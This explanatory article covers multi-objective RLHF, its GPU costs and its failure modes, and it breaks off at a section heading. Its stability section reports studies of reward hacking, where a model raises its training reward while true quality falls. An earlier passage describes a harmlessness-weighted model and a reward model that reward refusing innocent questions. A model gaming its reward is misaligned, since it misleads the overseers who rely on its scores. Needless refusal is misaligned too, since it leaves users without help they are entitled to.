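# Aligning language and diffusion models to several objectives: reinforcement learning, its GPU cost and the supervised alternatives

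## What it means to align a model to several objectives

Aligning a model means training it to produce the outputs people want. Pretraining teaches a language model only to continue text, and developers then train it further to answer questions. They usually want the answers to have several qualities, such as being helpful, harmless, accurate, brief and perhaps funny. Developers of image generators similarly want a picture to match its caption and look good. Each of these qualities is an objective. Multi-objective alignment means training a model toward several objectives at once, which is hard mainly because improving the model on one often makes it worse on another.

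Most multi-objective methods extend a procedure that researchers designed for a single objective, so it helps to start there.

### Training on a single reward

The procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps.

It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on (a token is a word or part of one), the training minimizes

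$$-\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where π is the model and the term inside the logarithm is the probability that it gives to the next token of the good response. To show what such further training does, Lambert gives two models a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then drifts into senators, executive orders and plant patents. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through SFT and the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of the two terms and stops.

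SFT supplies examples of good answers but no measure of better and worse. For that, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward. The raw material is human comparisons. In OpenAI's version, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, people ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and every pair in the ranking became a training example. The reward model r learns to make

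$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

as large as possible, where y_w is the response that people preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the predicted probability that a person prefers y_w. A lead of two points, for example, corresponds to a probability of about 88%. Some objectives need no learned model at all, because a rule can compute the reward, as when a program checks the answer to a sum.

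The third step is the reinforcement learning itself. The model generates responses, called rollouts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the end of SFT, and the average is over prompts and the model's own responses. The second term is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback-Leibler measure of the distance between two distributions. The more likely training has made a response, the more this term lowers its score. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) sets β to 0.2, so a response that has become ten times more likely loses about 0.46 points. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates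 human judgment, and without it training tends to find odd outputs that score well but that no person would want. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, while a smaller one leaves more room to raise the reward.

Several algorithms optimize this objective. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a second learned network, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect at each point in a response. Training then makes a token more likely if it leads to more reward than expected and less likely if it leads to less. PPO also clips each update, so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in the favored direction. Wang and colleagues note that PPO holds four models in memory: the model being trained, the frozen reference, the reward model and the value model.

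Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three responses earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3, training pushes the probability of the third up and that of the first down equally hard, and does not push the second either way.

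Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the reinforcement-learning loop. The penalized objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving this formula for r expresses a response's reward through the model's own probabilities, up to a constant that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. Training can therefore use a fixed collection of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model and no rollouts.

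Rewards also apply to image generators, although these mostly work differently from language models. *Image Generation Models* (2026), which traces the idea to physics, describes how a diffusion model trains on pictures with added random noise and learns to reverse the process that added it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each of T steps, the network estimates what the clean picture would look like, and the program uses that estimate to remove a little of the noise. *Generating radio continuum survey maps of arbitrary size with latent diffusion models* (2026), an application in astronomy, adds that running the network twice per step improves the result. One picture thus takes many passes through the network, and a reward model typically scores only the finished picture.

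The computation used in this training is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour. Lambert reports that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Both figures are for Nvidia's H800. An older A100 does less computation in an hour, so comparing GPU-hours across different hardware can mislead.

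### From one reward to several

With K objectives, each response receives K rewards in place of one: r₁ for helpfulness, r₂ for harmlessness, and so on. Someone then has to decide how much each objective matters. The usual device, in the notation of *Meta-Aligner* (2026), is a preference vector w = (w₁, …, w_K) of weights that are never negative and that sum to one. Linear scalarization turns the K rewards into a single number by a weighted sum:

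$$r_w(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_K r_K(x,y)$$

This number can take the place of r in the penalized objective, and everything else stays as it was. (The letters vary between papers. Lee and colleagues write M for the number of objectives and N for the number of preference vectors, and other authors do the reverse.)

The table below shows five imaginary models and their average rewards on a scale from 0 to 10. The last three columns give the weighted sum of these rewards for three preference vectors.

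| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at weights 0.9 / 0.1 | Sum at 0.5 / 0.5 | Sum at 0.1 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | **8.4** | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | **7.0** | 7.0 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| D | 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| E | 2 | 10 | 2.8 | 6.0 | **9.2** |

Model B beats model C on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so C is a poor choice for anyone who cares only about these two qualities. B is said to Pareto-dominate C. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines dominance as being at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front, here A, B, D and E. Moving from one model on the front to another always lowers at least one score. For example, going from B to A gains two points of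 helpfulness and loses four of harmlessness. The scores alone don't determine whether that is a good exchange, but a preference vector does. The three vectors in the table select A, B and E.

Model D is also on the Pareto front, but no preference vector selects it. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) also notes this known limit of weighted sums.

### Where the difficulty comes from

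Three facts about human preferences are easily confused but cause different amounts of trouble. A single user wants several qualities in one answer, different users weigh those qualities differently, and the qualities conflict, so that more of one means less of another.

The weights given to different objectives matter only when the objectives conflict. If the most helpful answer were also the most harmless one, any sensible weights would lead to the same model, even if users disagreed about them. When objectives conflict but everybody accepts the same compromise, one model is still enough. Alignment becomes expensive when the objectives conflict and users want different compromises. For instance, a homework helper for children and an assistant for toxicologists could hardly share one setting for harmlessness.

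Lee and colleagues give an example of conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in a single model. They trained a version of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to read the preference vector in its prompt, and asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, geese, turkeys and other small game, then elk, moose and bear, and recommended hunting as an exciting way to spend time outdoors. With equal weights, it gave a similar list without the large animals and added that the user should check local laws and obtain a license. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

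The middle answer is the most interesting because it keeps most of the information and adds a caution. The refusal comes from a setting that gives helpfulness no weight, so an empty answer isn't penalized. "Harmless" here means whatever the harmlessness reward model scores highly, and it is reasonable to doubt that refusing to discuss hunting, which is legal in many places, prevents any harm.

Lee and colleagues measured how common such conflict is by scoring responses from a model that had been through only SFT and counting how often two reward models put a pair of responses in the same order. Unrelated rewards would agree on half the pairs. The rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed on only 26% in each of two collections of dialogue prompts, and those for humor and helpfulness agreed on 36% to 38%. On a summarization task, the rewards for summary quality and for faithfulness to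 the source agreed on about 44%, which is close to chance. Such a pair leaves little trade-off to manage, because training can raise both rewards together.

The 26% figure probably overstates the conflict between the qualities themselves. Lee and colleagues found that, on one of the two collections, the harmlessness reward model gave high scores for refusing innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A different harmlessness model, which was not used in training, penalized the same refusals. Some of the measured conflict therefore comes from a flaw in one reward model. An earlier study by the AI company Anthropic, summarized by Wang and colleagues, also suggests that the qualities conflict less than they appear to. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did worse than chance at predicting judgments of harmlessness, and the reverse was also true, but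 one trained on both sets of comparisons predicted both well. Helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict, but how much depends largely on the question and on who or what is scoring.

### A fixed compromise or any preference on request

When objectives conflict, a developer has two options, which differ in cost. The developer can choose one preference vector and train a single model for it, or offer a range of trade-offs so that each user can ask for a different one.

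This choice is older than language models. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, separate problems in which the weights are known before training from problems in which they are not. Their example is a public transport system that has to balance travel time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. Replanning every day may be infeasible, so it can be better to compute in advance a set of plans that contains a best one for any price. This takes more computation than a single plan but is done only once. Hayes and colleagues similarly say that a single policy (in this field, a rule for choosing actions, such as a trained model) is enough if the preferences are fully known and unlikely to change, and that otherwise one needs several.

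A fixed compromise usually takes less compute than the alternatives, but it seldom takes only one training run. Hayes and colleagues object that developers who combine all the objectives into one reward are guessing, since equal changes in the weights do not produce equal changes in behavior. In the invented table, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.4 to 0.6 changes nothing, because B remains the best choice, but raising it to 0.7 replaces B with A and cuts harmlessness from 7 to 3. A developer who dislikes the outcome has to adjust the weights and train again, perhaps several times. Hayes and colleagues add that this leaves engineers to make value judgments that should belong to other people, who could choose better if they saw the available trade-offs side by side.

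The compute needed to serve any preference on request depends heavily on the method. The most direct approach, multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), does a separate reinforcement-learning run for every preference vector. Two objectives with weights in steps of 0.1 give eleven vectors, the grid on which Lee and colleagues tested their models. Three objectives at the same spacing give 66 and four give 286, so few people would do a run for every vector. The alternatives train one model per objective and combine the models afterwards, or train a single model that takes the preference vector as part of its input, as in the hunting example.

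The task starts with a base model, K rewards, P preference vectors and a budget in GPU-hours. The aim is to produce one or more models whose trade-offs, at each of the P preferences, lie as close to the Pareto front as the budget allows. A fixed compromise is the case where P equals one. The GPU-hours MORLHF needs grow in proportion to P. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) claim that supervised fine-tuning alone can achieve this aim in about a tenth of those GPU-hours.

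## Estimating the GPU cost of one reinforcement-learning run

Estimating the cost of MORLHF starts with the cost of a single reinforcement-learning run. A developer can estimate this in advance by counting the computation and memory that each part of a training step needs. The time GPUs spend waiting is harder to predict, and in many real runs it accounts for most of the cost.

### What happens in one training step

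Nearly all the computation in a training step consists of passing tokens through a network. Reading or writing one token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from that token takes about 4 more per parameter, because the program must work back through the network to find how each parameter should change. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these standard approximations to compare the cost of different kinds of training.

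The step begins with the model generating its rollouts one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. This takes 2 operations per parameter per token. Developers usually run generation in a separate program built for speed, called an inference engine. The engine needs its own copy of the weights and a KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process earlier tokens again. In synchronous training, the usual form, the rest of the step can't start until the last response is complete.

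The reward models then score the responses. A reward model reads all the tokens of a finished response at once, which is fast, and it takes 2 operations per token for each of its parameters. K learned rewards need K such passes, but they all score the same rollouts, so an extra objective adds no generation. A rule-based reward takes almost no compute. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained two models to reason in Cantonese. In the first stage of their reinforcement learning, a program checked the answers to arithmetic problems, and scoring 19,200 responses took about 11 seconds in total.

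The frozen reference model also processes the responses to compute the probabilities for the KL penalty, which takes another 2 operations per parameter. Many programs also run the current model over its own responses again, because the inference engine's arithmetic differs slightly from that of the training program. The program then computes each response's advantage, which is the amount by which its reward exceeds the baseline. Under GRPO this takes a few sums over each group's rewards, whereas PPO requires a prediction from the value model at every token, which takes 2 more operations per parameter.

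The update costs 6 operations per parameter per token. It needs more memory than any other part of the step, but it processes all the tokens in parallel and keeps the GPUs busy. The program then copies the new weights to the inference engine so that the updated model generates the next batch of rollouts. Copying involves almost no arithmetic, but generation cannot restart until the copy is complete.

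Cheng and colleagues timed these parts during their first stage. One of their two models has 8 billion parameters, and the other is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

| Part of the step | Share of time, 8B model | Share of time, 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 37% | 23% |
| Computing probabilities | 16% | 28% |
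| Updating the model | 22% | 41% |
| Restarting the inference engine and copying weights | 15% | 5% |
| Everything else | 10% | 3% |

For the smaller model, restarting and copying took almost as long as computing probabilities, although an estimate based on counting operations would assign them no time. The responses in this stage were fairly short, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. In the second stage, which had harder tasks and a limit of 16,384 tokens, generation took 81% of the time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one.

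### What has to fit in memory

Memory determines the smallest number of GPUs that can do the run. A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter in the usual 16-bit format. A model in training needs about nine times as much. *BAdam* (2024) gives the breakdown: 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it, 4 for the gradient (the direction in which to change the parameter) and 8 for two running averages used by Adam, the algorithm that usually turns gradients into updates. The total is 18 bytes per parameter, or 126 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) gives the same figure. Other sources count 16 bytes, with the gradient stored in 16 bits.

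The table applies these figures to the four main methods, assuming that every model has 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The language model | None | 126 GB |
| DPO | The language model | Reference | 140 GB |
| GRPO, one reward model | The language model | Reference, reward model | 154 GB |
| PPO, one reward model | The language model, value model | Reference, reward model | 280 GB |
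| Each extra reward model | | One more | +14 GB |

PPO's value model adds by far the most memory. Removing it saves 45% of the memory in this example, in line with *What Broke & Why* (2026), which puts GRPO's saving at close to half. Extra objectives add less, since going from one reward model to three takes another 28 GB, or less if the reward models are smaller than the language model. PPO's memory requirements have long limited who could use it. *Efficient RLHF* (2023), which studies ways to reduce them, omits PPO with full fine-tuning from its experiments because of "its extreme cost".

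The run needs more memory than the table shows, because the update also needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and the inference engine needs its KV cache and its copy of the weights. Even SFT would not fit on a single 80 GB GPU, so the program has to spread each model over several.

LoRA greatly reduces the memory required. It trains only small added matrices, so gradients and running averages are needed for only a small fraction of the parameters. Switching the matrices off also restores the original model, which can serve as the reference without a second copy. A simpler optimizer also saves memory. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) replaces AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with plain stochastic gradient descent, which keeps no running averages. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this cut peak memory by 15.7 GB, and the averages brought no improvement in reinforcement learning.

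Mixture-of-experts models need more memory than their speed suggests, because all the parameters have to be in memory even though each token uses only some of them. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 30B model with DPO, it ran out of memory on 16 GPUs because the weights, optimizer state and reference model all had to be in memory at once. They got 32 GPUs on a day when their university's cluster was unusually free. The run took 115 GPU-hours for 14,679 preference pairs, compared with 107 GPU-hours for SFT on the same model.

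### Counting the operations

With N parameters and T tokens, SFT takes about 6NT operations. For GRPO, Shen and colleagues add up the parts of the step:

$$\underbrace{2NT}_{\text{generate}} + \underbrace{2NT}_{\text{reference model}} + \underbrace{6NT}_{\text{update}} = 10NT$$

Without a KL penalty, the run needs no reference model and the total falls to 8NT. N is the number of parameters active for each token, so it is 3 billion for the 30B model above. The total has no term for rewards because Shen and colleagues computed them with a rule.

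PPO often makes several passes over each batch of rollouts, which its clipping is meant to make safe. The program can reuse the responses and the reference probabilities, so only the update repeats. With four passes, the total is 2 + 2 + 4 × 6 = 28 operations per parameter per token. A value model of the same size adds 2 for its predictions and 24 for its four updates, for a total of 54.

For example, a model with 7 billion parameters might learn from 160,000 responses of 128 tokens each, or 20.5 million tokens in total, ignoring the prompts. At 10 operations per parameter per token, the run needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

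Converting this to GPU-hours requires the GPU's utilization, the share of its peak speed that a program achieves. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports a utilization of about 31% for the SFT of a model for English and eight Indian languages. The Nvidia H200 GPUs used have a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, so each achieved about 305 trillion, or 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour.

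| Training on the same 20.5 million tokens | Operations per parameter per token | GPU-hours at 31% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6 | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without a reference model | 8 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reference model | 10 | 1.3 |
| The same with four passes per batch | 28 | 3.7 |
| The same with a value model | 54 | 7.0 |
| The same with three 7B reward models | 60 | 7.8 |

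By this count, a simple form of reinforcement learning uses 1.7 times as much GPU compute as SFT on the same number of tokens, while full PPO with three rewards uses ten times as much. The three reward models account for only a tenth of the PPO total.

The operation count is fairly reliable for comparing two runs that generate their responses in the same way. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 300 steps, once while also training the value model and once with a frozen one. By their count, PPO takes 18 operations per parameter per token, including 2 for generation. Freezing the value model removes its update and lowers the total to 12, a third less. Measured GPU time fell by 28%, from 388 to 281 GPU-hours.

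### Why real runs cost so much more

The same count is a poor forecast of the total GPU time. In the second stage of their reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues trained the 30B model on 57,600 responses, which averaged about 3,700 tokens. They used no KL penalty, so the estimate is 8 operations per token for each of the 3 billion active parameters. At the 305 trillion operations per second in the example, the run would take about 5 GPU-hours, but it took 1,223.

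Only part of the gap comes from reinforcement learning. SFT of the same model on the same type of GPU took 107 GPU-hours, about twelve times its own estimate, so this combination of model and cluster was already far from efficient. After accounting for this, a factor of about 21 remains to be explained. In other words, each token in the reinforcement-learning run took about 29 times as much GPU time as a token in SFT, while the count of operations gives a ratio of 1.3.

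Much of the difference comes from writing responses one token at a time. To produce each token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. Generating many responses at once lets the GPU use each reading for all of them, but this helps only up to a point. When Raj and colleagues ran their finished model on one H200, it wrote 346 tokens per second for a single request and 1,165 for sixteen at once. During SFT, the same model processed about 7,300 tokens per second on each GPU, even though training takes three times as many operations per token. Larger batches would narrow this gap but not close it.

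Replacing PPO with GRPO saves the value model's compute and memory, but GRPO still generates tokens slowly, one after another (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). DPO has no rollouts, so it uses the hardware much as SFT does.

Long responses make the problem worse, because the whole batch waits for the last one. In the 30B run, generation took 770 seconds of a typical 889-second step. Some responses reached the 16,384-token limit, more than four times the average length, and most of the GPUs' capacity sat idle while they finished. *BatchGen* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the last eight or fewer responses in a batch, each over 40,000 tokens long, took 30% to 80% of the generation time. During that time, there was at most one unfinished response for every two GPUs.

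Reinforcement learning also needs several responses to each prompt, while SFT can learn from one. GRPO typically uses groups of 8 or 16, and the model learns nothing from a group whose responses all earn the same reward. Before their second stage, Cheng and colleagues tested 13,225 questions and found that the model never solved 28% of them and always solved another 18%. Dropping these questions cut rollout compute by 46%. But the test took about 97,000 rollouts, more than the 30B model's training run. The 1,223 GPU-hours exclude the test, because they are the length of the training run multiplied by the number of GPUs.

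Raj and colleagues instead discarded uninformative groups during training and generated replacements. This added a modest amount of extra work in their main run, where they discarded 238 responses to keep 2,048 at the final step. In a separate experiment with many questions that were too easy or too hard, the replacements made each step take 2.27 times as long.

For these reasons, the example's estimate of a few GPU-hours is too low, although the 128-token limit on responses keeps the longest from holding up the others for long. The first stage of Cheng and colleagues' 8B run is closer to the example than the second. It took 11 GPU-hours for 19,200 responses, and at that rate 160,000 would take about 90. That is probably too high for the example, because the responses in that run contained reasoning and were longer than 128 tokens. Timing a few steps on the actual hardware and multiplying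 by the number of steps is more sensible, with some margin because responses can grow longer during training.

### Two ledgers that point in opposite directions

Complete records of a project's compute use are rare, and two from 2026 seem to conflict on whether reinforcement learning requires a lot of compute. Cheng and colleagues used 1,697 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning across both stages and both models, or 2,472 including three failed attempts. SFT and DPO together took 283 GPU-hours, so reinforcement learning accounted for 86% of the GPU-hours in the successful runs. The paper also gives a figure of 327 GPU-hours for all earlier training, which does not match its own stage-by-stage record. The initial pretraining on Cantonese text took a further 302 chip-hours on Google's TPUs, which are a different kind of chip.

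Raj and colleagues report the opposite proportions. Reinforcement learning of their released model took 763 GPU-hours and SFT took about 17,205, so reinforcement learning was only 4% of the two combined.

The projects are easier to compare without the 8B model, because that leaves each with a mixture-of-experts model of about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active.

| | Cheng and colleagues, 30B model | Raj and colleagues |
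|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed in SFT | 0.53 billion | 80.5 billion in the last stage alone |
| GPU-hours for SFT | 107 | About 17,205 |
| Reinforcement-learning steps | 300 | 40 |
| Responses per step | 192 | 2,048 |
| Responses in total | 57,600 | 81,920 |
| Length of responses | Average about 3,700 tokens | Median 2,527 tokens at the last step |
| GPU-hours for this reinforcement learning | 1,223 | 763 |

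The figures for Cheng and colleagues' reinforcement learning cover the second stage, and the first added only 33 GPU-hours. The two runs are similar in size, although Raj and colleagues generated more responses. The response lengths were probably similar too, since a few very long responses pull an average well above the median. Raj and colleagues used over a third fewer GPU-hours, partly because their GPUs were newer. The number of steps probably also mattered, because each step waits for its slowest response, which happens 300 times in a run with 300 small steps but only 40 times in one with 40 large steps.

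The projects differ most in their SFT. The last stage of Raj and colleagues' SFT processed about 150 times as many tokens as Cheng and colleagues' entire SFT, and it followed two earlier stages and a first pass over the same data. Cheng and colleagues could hardly have used more data, because hardly any written reasoning in Cantonese exists. Reinforcement learning needs only questions and a way to check the answers, so it can continue when example responses run out.

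The share of a budget that goes to reinforcement learning thus depends mainly on how much SFT comes before it, and is a poor guide to how much GPU time a run takes. The recorded figures for a run are fairly close, at roughly 800 to 1,200 GPU-hours for a model of this kind with long responses. The lower figure understates the total GPU time used, because Raj and colleagues' record excludes retries, discarded runs and tests.

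### Making generation faster

Generation takes most of the time when responses are long, so engineers have focused on speeding it up. The most common method is speculative decoding. A small draft model, or another fast source of guesses, proposes the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. The acceptance rule leaves the main model's output probabilities unchanged. The method saves time when the guesses are good, because checking several tokens together takes little longer than generating one.

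*Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that speculative decoding made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast for models with 8 billion parameters. The whole step became at most 1.41 times as fast, because the other parts took as long as before. The paper's figure of about 2.5 times for a model with 235 billion parameters comes from a simulation. In actual large-scale training, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports that generation became about twice as fast and the entire process 1.7 times as fast, which implies that generation had been taking about four-fifths of the time.

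Draft models are awkward to use in reinforcement learning. The main model changes at every step, so a fixed draft model gradually gets worse at predicting it. Intern-S2-Preview's developers avoided this by training the draft model alongside the main one. *NgramRL* (2026) points out that a draft model also takes up GPU memory, which is already full. It therefore takes its guesses from the model's earlier responses, since the same prompts come up again during training. *BubbleSpec* (2026) adds that draft models lose much of their advantage at the large batch sizes typical of rollouts. It prepares guesses for later steps on GPUs that would otherwise be waiting for the last responses.

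Other systems deal with the slowest responses directly. When only a few remain, BatchGen spreads each of them over several idle GPUs and switches to less precise 8-bit arithmetic. This cuts generation time by only 5% to 10%, although those responses can take 30% to 80% of the time. *TAILROLL* (2026) reports larger savings on competition mathematics with a 14-billion-parameter model and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Generation time fell by 34%, and the time for the whole step fell by 22%, from 52 minutes to 41.

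Generating shorter responses also reduces GPU time. Li and colleagues trained a value model until it could predict from an unfinished solution whether the answer would be right, then froze it and used its predictions as the reward. They could then stop responses at 4,096 tokens, which left about half incomplete. The resulting model still did better than one trained with ordinary PPO at the same limit, and took 19% fewer GPU-hours. That figure excludes the 800 steps of ordinary PPO that produced the value model, so the method saves GPU time overall only if later runs can reuse the value model. Li and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. Predicting a score for helpfulness or harmlessness from an unfinished response may be harder.

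## Keeping a run stable

A run that collapses still uses GPU-hours, and reinforcement learning can collapse in ways that SFT can't. SFT trains on a fixed set of responses, so if one update makes the model worse, the next batch still contains good responses and tends to correct it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the next batch itself. An update that makes a bad kind of response more likely puts more such responses into that batch, and if they earn high rewards, the following update makes them more likely still. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the main dangers of RLHF to this loop.

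### Exploiting an imperfect reward

In reward hacking, also called over-optimization, the reward keeps rising while the quality it should measure falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in 2023 by training against one reward model and checking the results with a better one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives their finding in a simple form:

$$R_{\text{true}} = d_0 + d_1\sqrt{\text{KL}} - d_2\,\text{KL}$$

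Here KL is the distance from the starting model, and the constants depend on the size of the reward model. True quality rises to a peak at a distance of (d₁/2d₂)², then falls back to its starting level at four times that distance.

Later work shows that an imperfect reward doesn't always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every score still ranks all responses correctly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that errors among the highest-scoring responses cause most of the damage, which makes sense because training pushes the model toward those responses.

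The rise and fall also appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, each with a checklist of criteria. A cheap language model judged which criteria a response met, and the share of criteria met was the reward. Every 20 steps, this training judge and a stronger one both graded answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while the training judge's score had climbed to 72%. If the training judge were merely too generous, its scores would be higher throughout, but the two curves would not move in opposite directions.

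Their remedy is to ignore a random part of each checklist at every step, so that no single trick always raises the score. On science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4% with half the criteria ignored, compared with 50.4% in the ordinary run. But the ordinary run had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it at its peak would have helped more. Finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much as the cheap one.

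Another option is to retrain the reward model on fresh human comparisons, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less than the one before. The gradient norm, which measures how strongly a batch affects the parameters, can also serve as a warning sign. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model learning math from a language-model judge. The norm rose just as the true reward collapsed, and adding a penalty on large gradients prevented the collapse.

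### Too weak or too strong a KL penalty

The KL penalty is the standard protection against reward hacking, but its strength β is hard to set. The exact solution of the penalized objective contains the factor exp(r/β), where r is the reward. With β at 0.2, a one-point advantage in reward raises a response's odds against another about 150-fold. With β at 5, the odds rise only 22%, so the model hardly learns. With β at 0.02, they rise by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, and the model would produce almost nothing but the response with the highest reward, even if the reward model scored it wrongly.

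In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), raising β kept a 1-billion-parameter model closer to its starting point but also limited its exploration. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) removed the reference model. Without it, a 2.8-billion-parameter model kept drifting and eventually over-optimized, even with a clipping range of 0.0001 instead of the usual 0.2. Clipping limits the size of each update, but many small updates in the same direction still add up.

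Because the penalty slows learning, some developers now drop it when a rule computes the reward. This is reasonable for arithmetic, where a correct answer stays correct however far the model has moved. A learned reward model is less dependable on responses unlike those it was trained on, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty with such a model risks reward hacking.

A run can go wrong even when KL stays small. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a penalized run still maximizes the same wrong reward, only over a smaller set of models. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a GRPO run on legal reasoning in which the reward rose between steps 15 and 45 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. KL never reached 0.01. By the end of the full run, the model's answers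 to 141 of 320 test questions had gone from right to wrong, and only 4 had gone from wrong to right. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

How a program computes the penalty also matters. Exact KL requires summing over every possible response, so programs estimate it from the sampled tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimates, both calculated from ρ, the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current model's. A program can subtract either estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

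| Estimate for each token | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| −log ρ | Stable | Unstable |
| ρ − 1 − log ρ | Collapse | Stable |

Both estimates give the right KL on average, but they can still produce the wrong update. When the first is added to the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise without restraining the model, and raising β won't stop the model from drifting. With this setup, Llama 3.1 8B was unstable at three of the four values of β that Shah and colleagues tried. Subtracting the first estimate from the reward is the only one of the four options with an unbiased gradient, and it also led to better models.

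### Wrong baselines and empty groups

Another weakness of PPO is its value model, which developers often start as a copy of the reward model because both produce a single number. A reward model is trained to score finished responses, so its scores for unfinished ones can be badly off. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that on tasks that need long reasoning, these errors make responses much shorter and lower validation scores as soon as training starts.

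*VAPO* (2025) uses two remedies from an earlier method, VC-PPO. The first is to train the value model on responses from a fixed language model until it predicts well, and only then start reinforcement learning. The second is to change λ, a setting that determines how much the final reward counts at earlier tokens. At a typical λ of 0.95, the final reward has only 0.6% of its weight 100 tokens earlier, so the value model learns almost nothing about the start of a long response. VC-PPO therefore sets λ to 1 for training the value model and keeps 0.95 for the language model. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) adopts these remedies, finds them insufficient, and has the value model write out some reasoning before predicting.

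GRPO avoids the value model, but groups with equal rewards provide no learning signal, and they become more common as the trained model improves. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of eight answers has equal rewards with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 43% at 0.9 and 92% at 0.99. The share of such groups is easy to log, and filtering the questions in advance, as Cheng and colleagues did, keeps it low.

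Learned reward models seldom give exactly equal scores, but GRPO can magnify small differences in score. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so two responses with rewards of 5.00 and 5.01 receive the same advantages as two with rewards of 1 and 9. A meaningless difference can therefore affect training as much as a real one. Ackermann and colleagues use Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division.

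### Loss of variety

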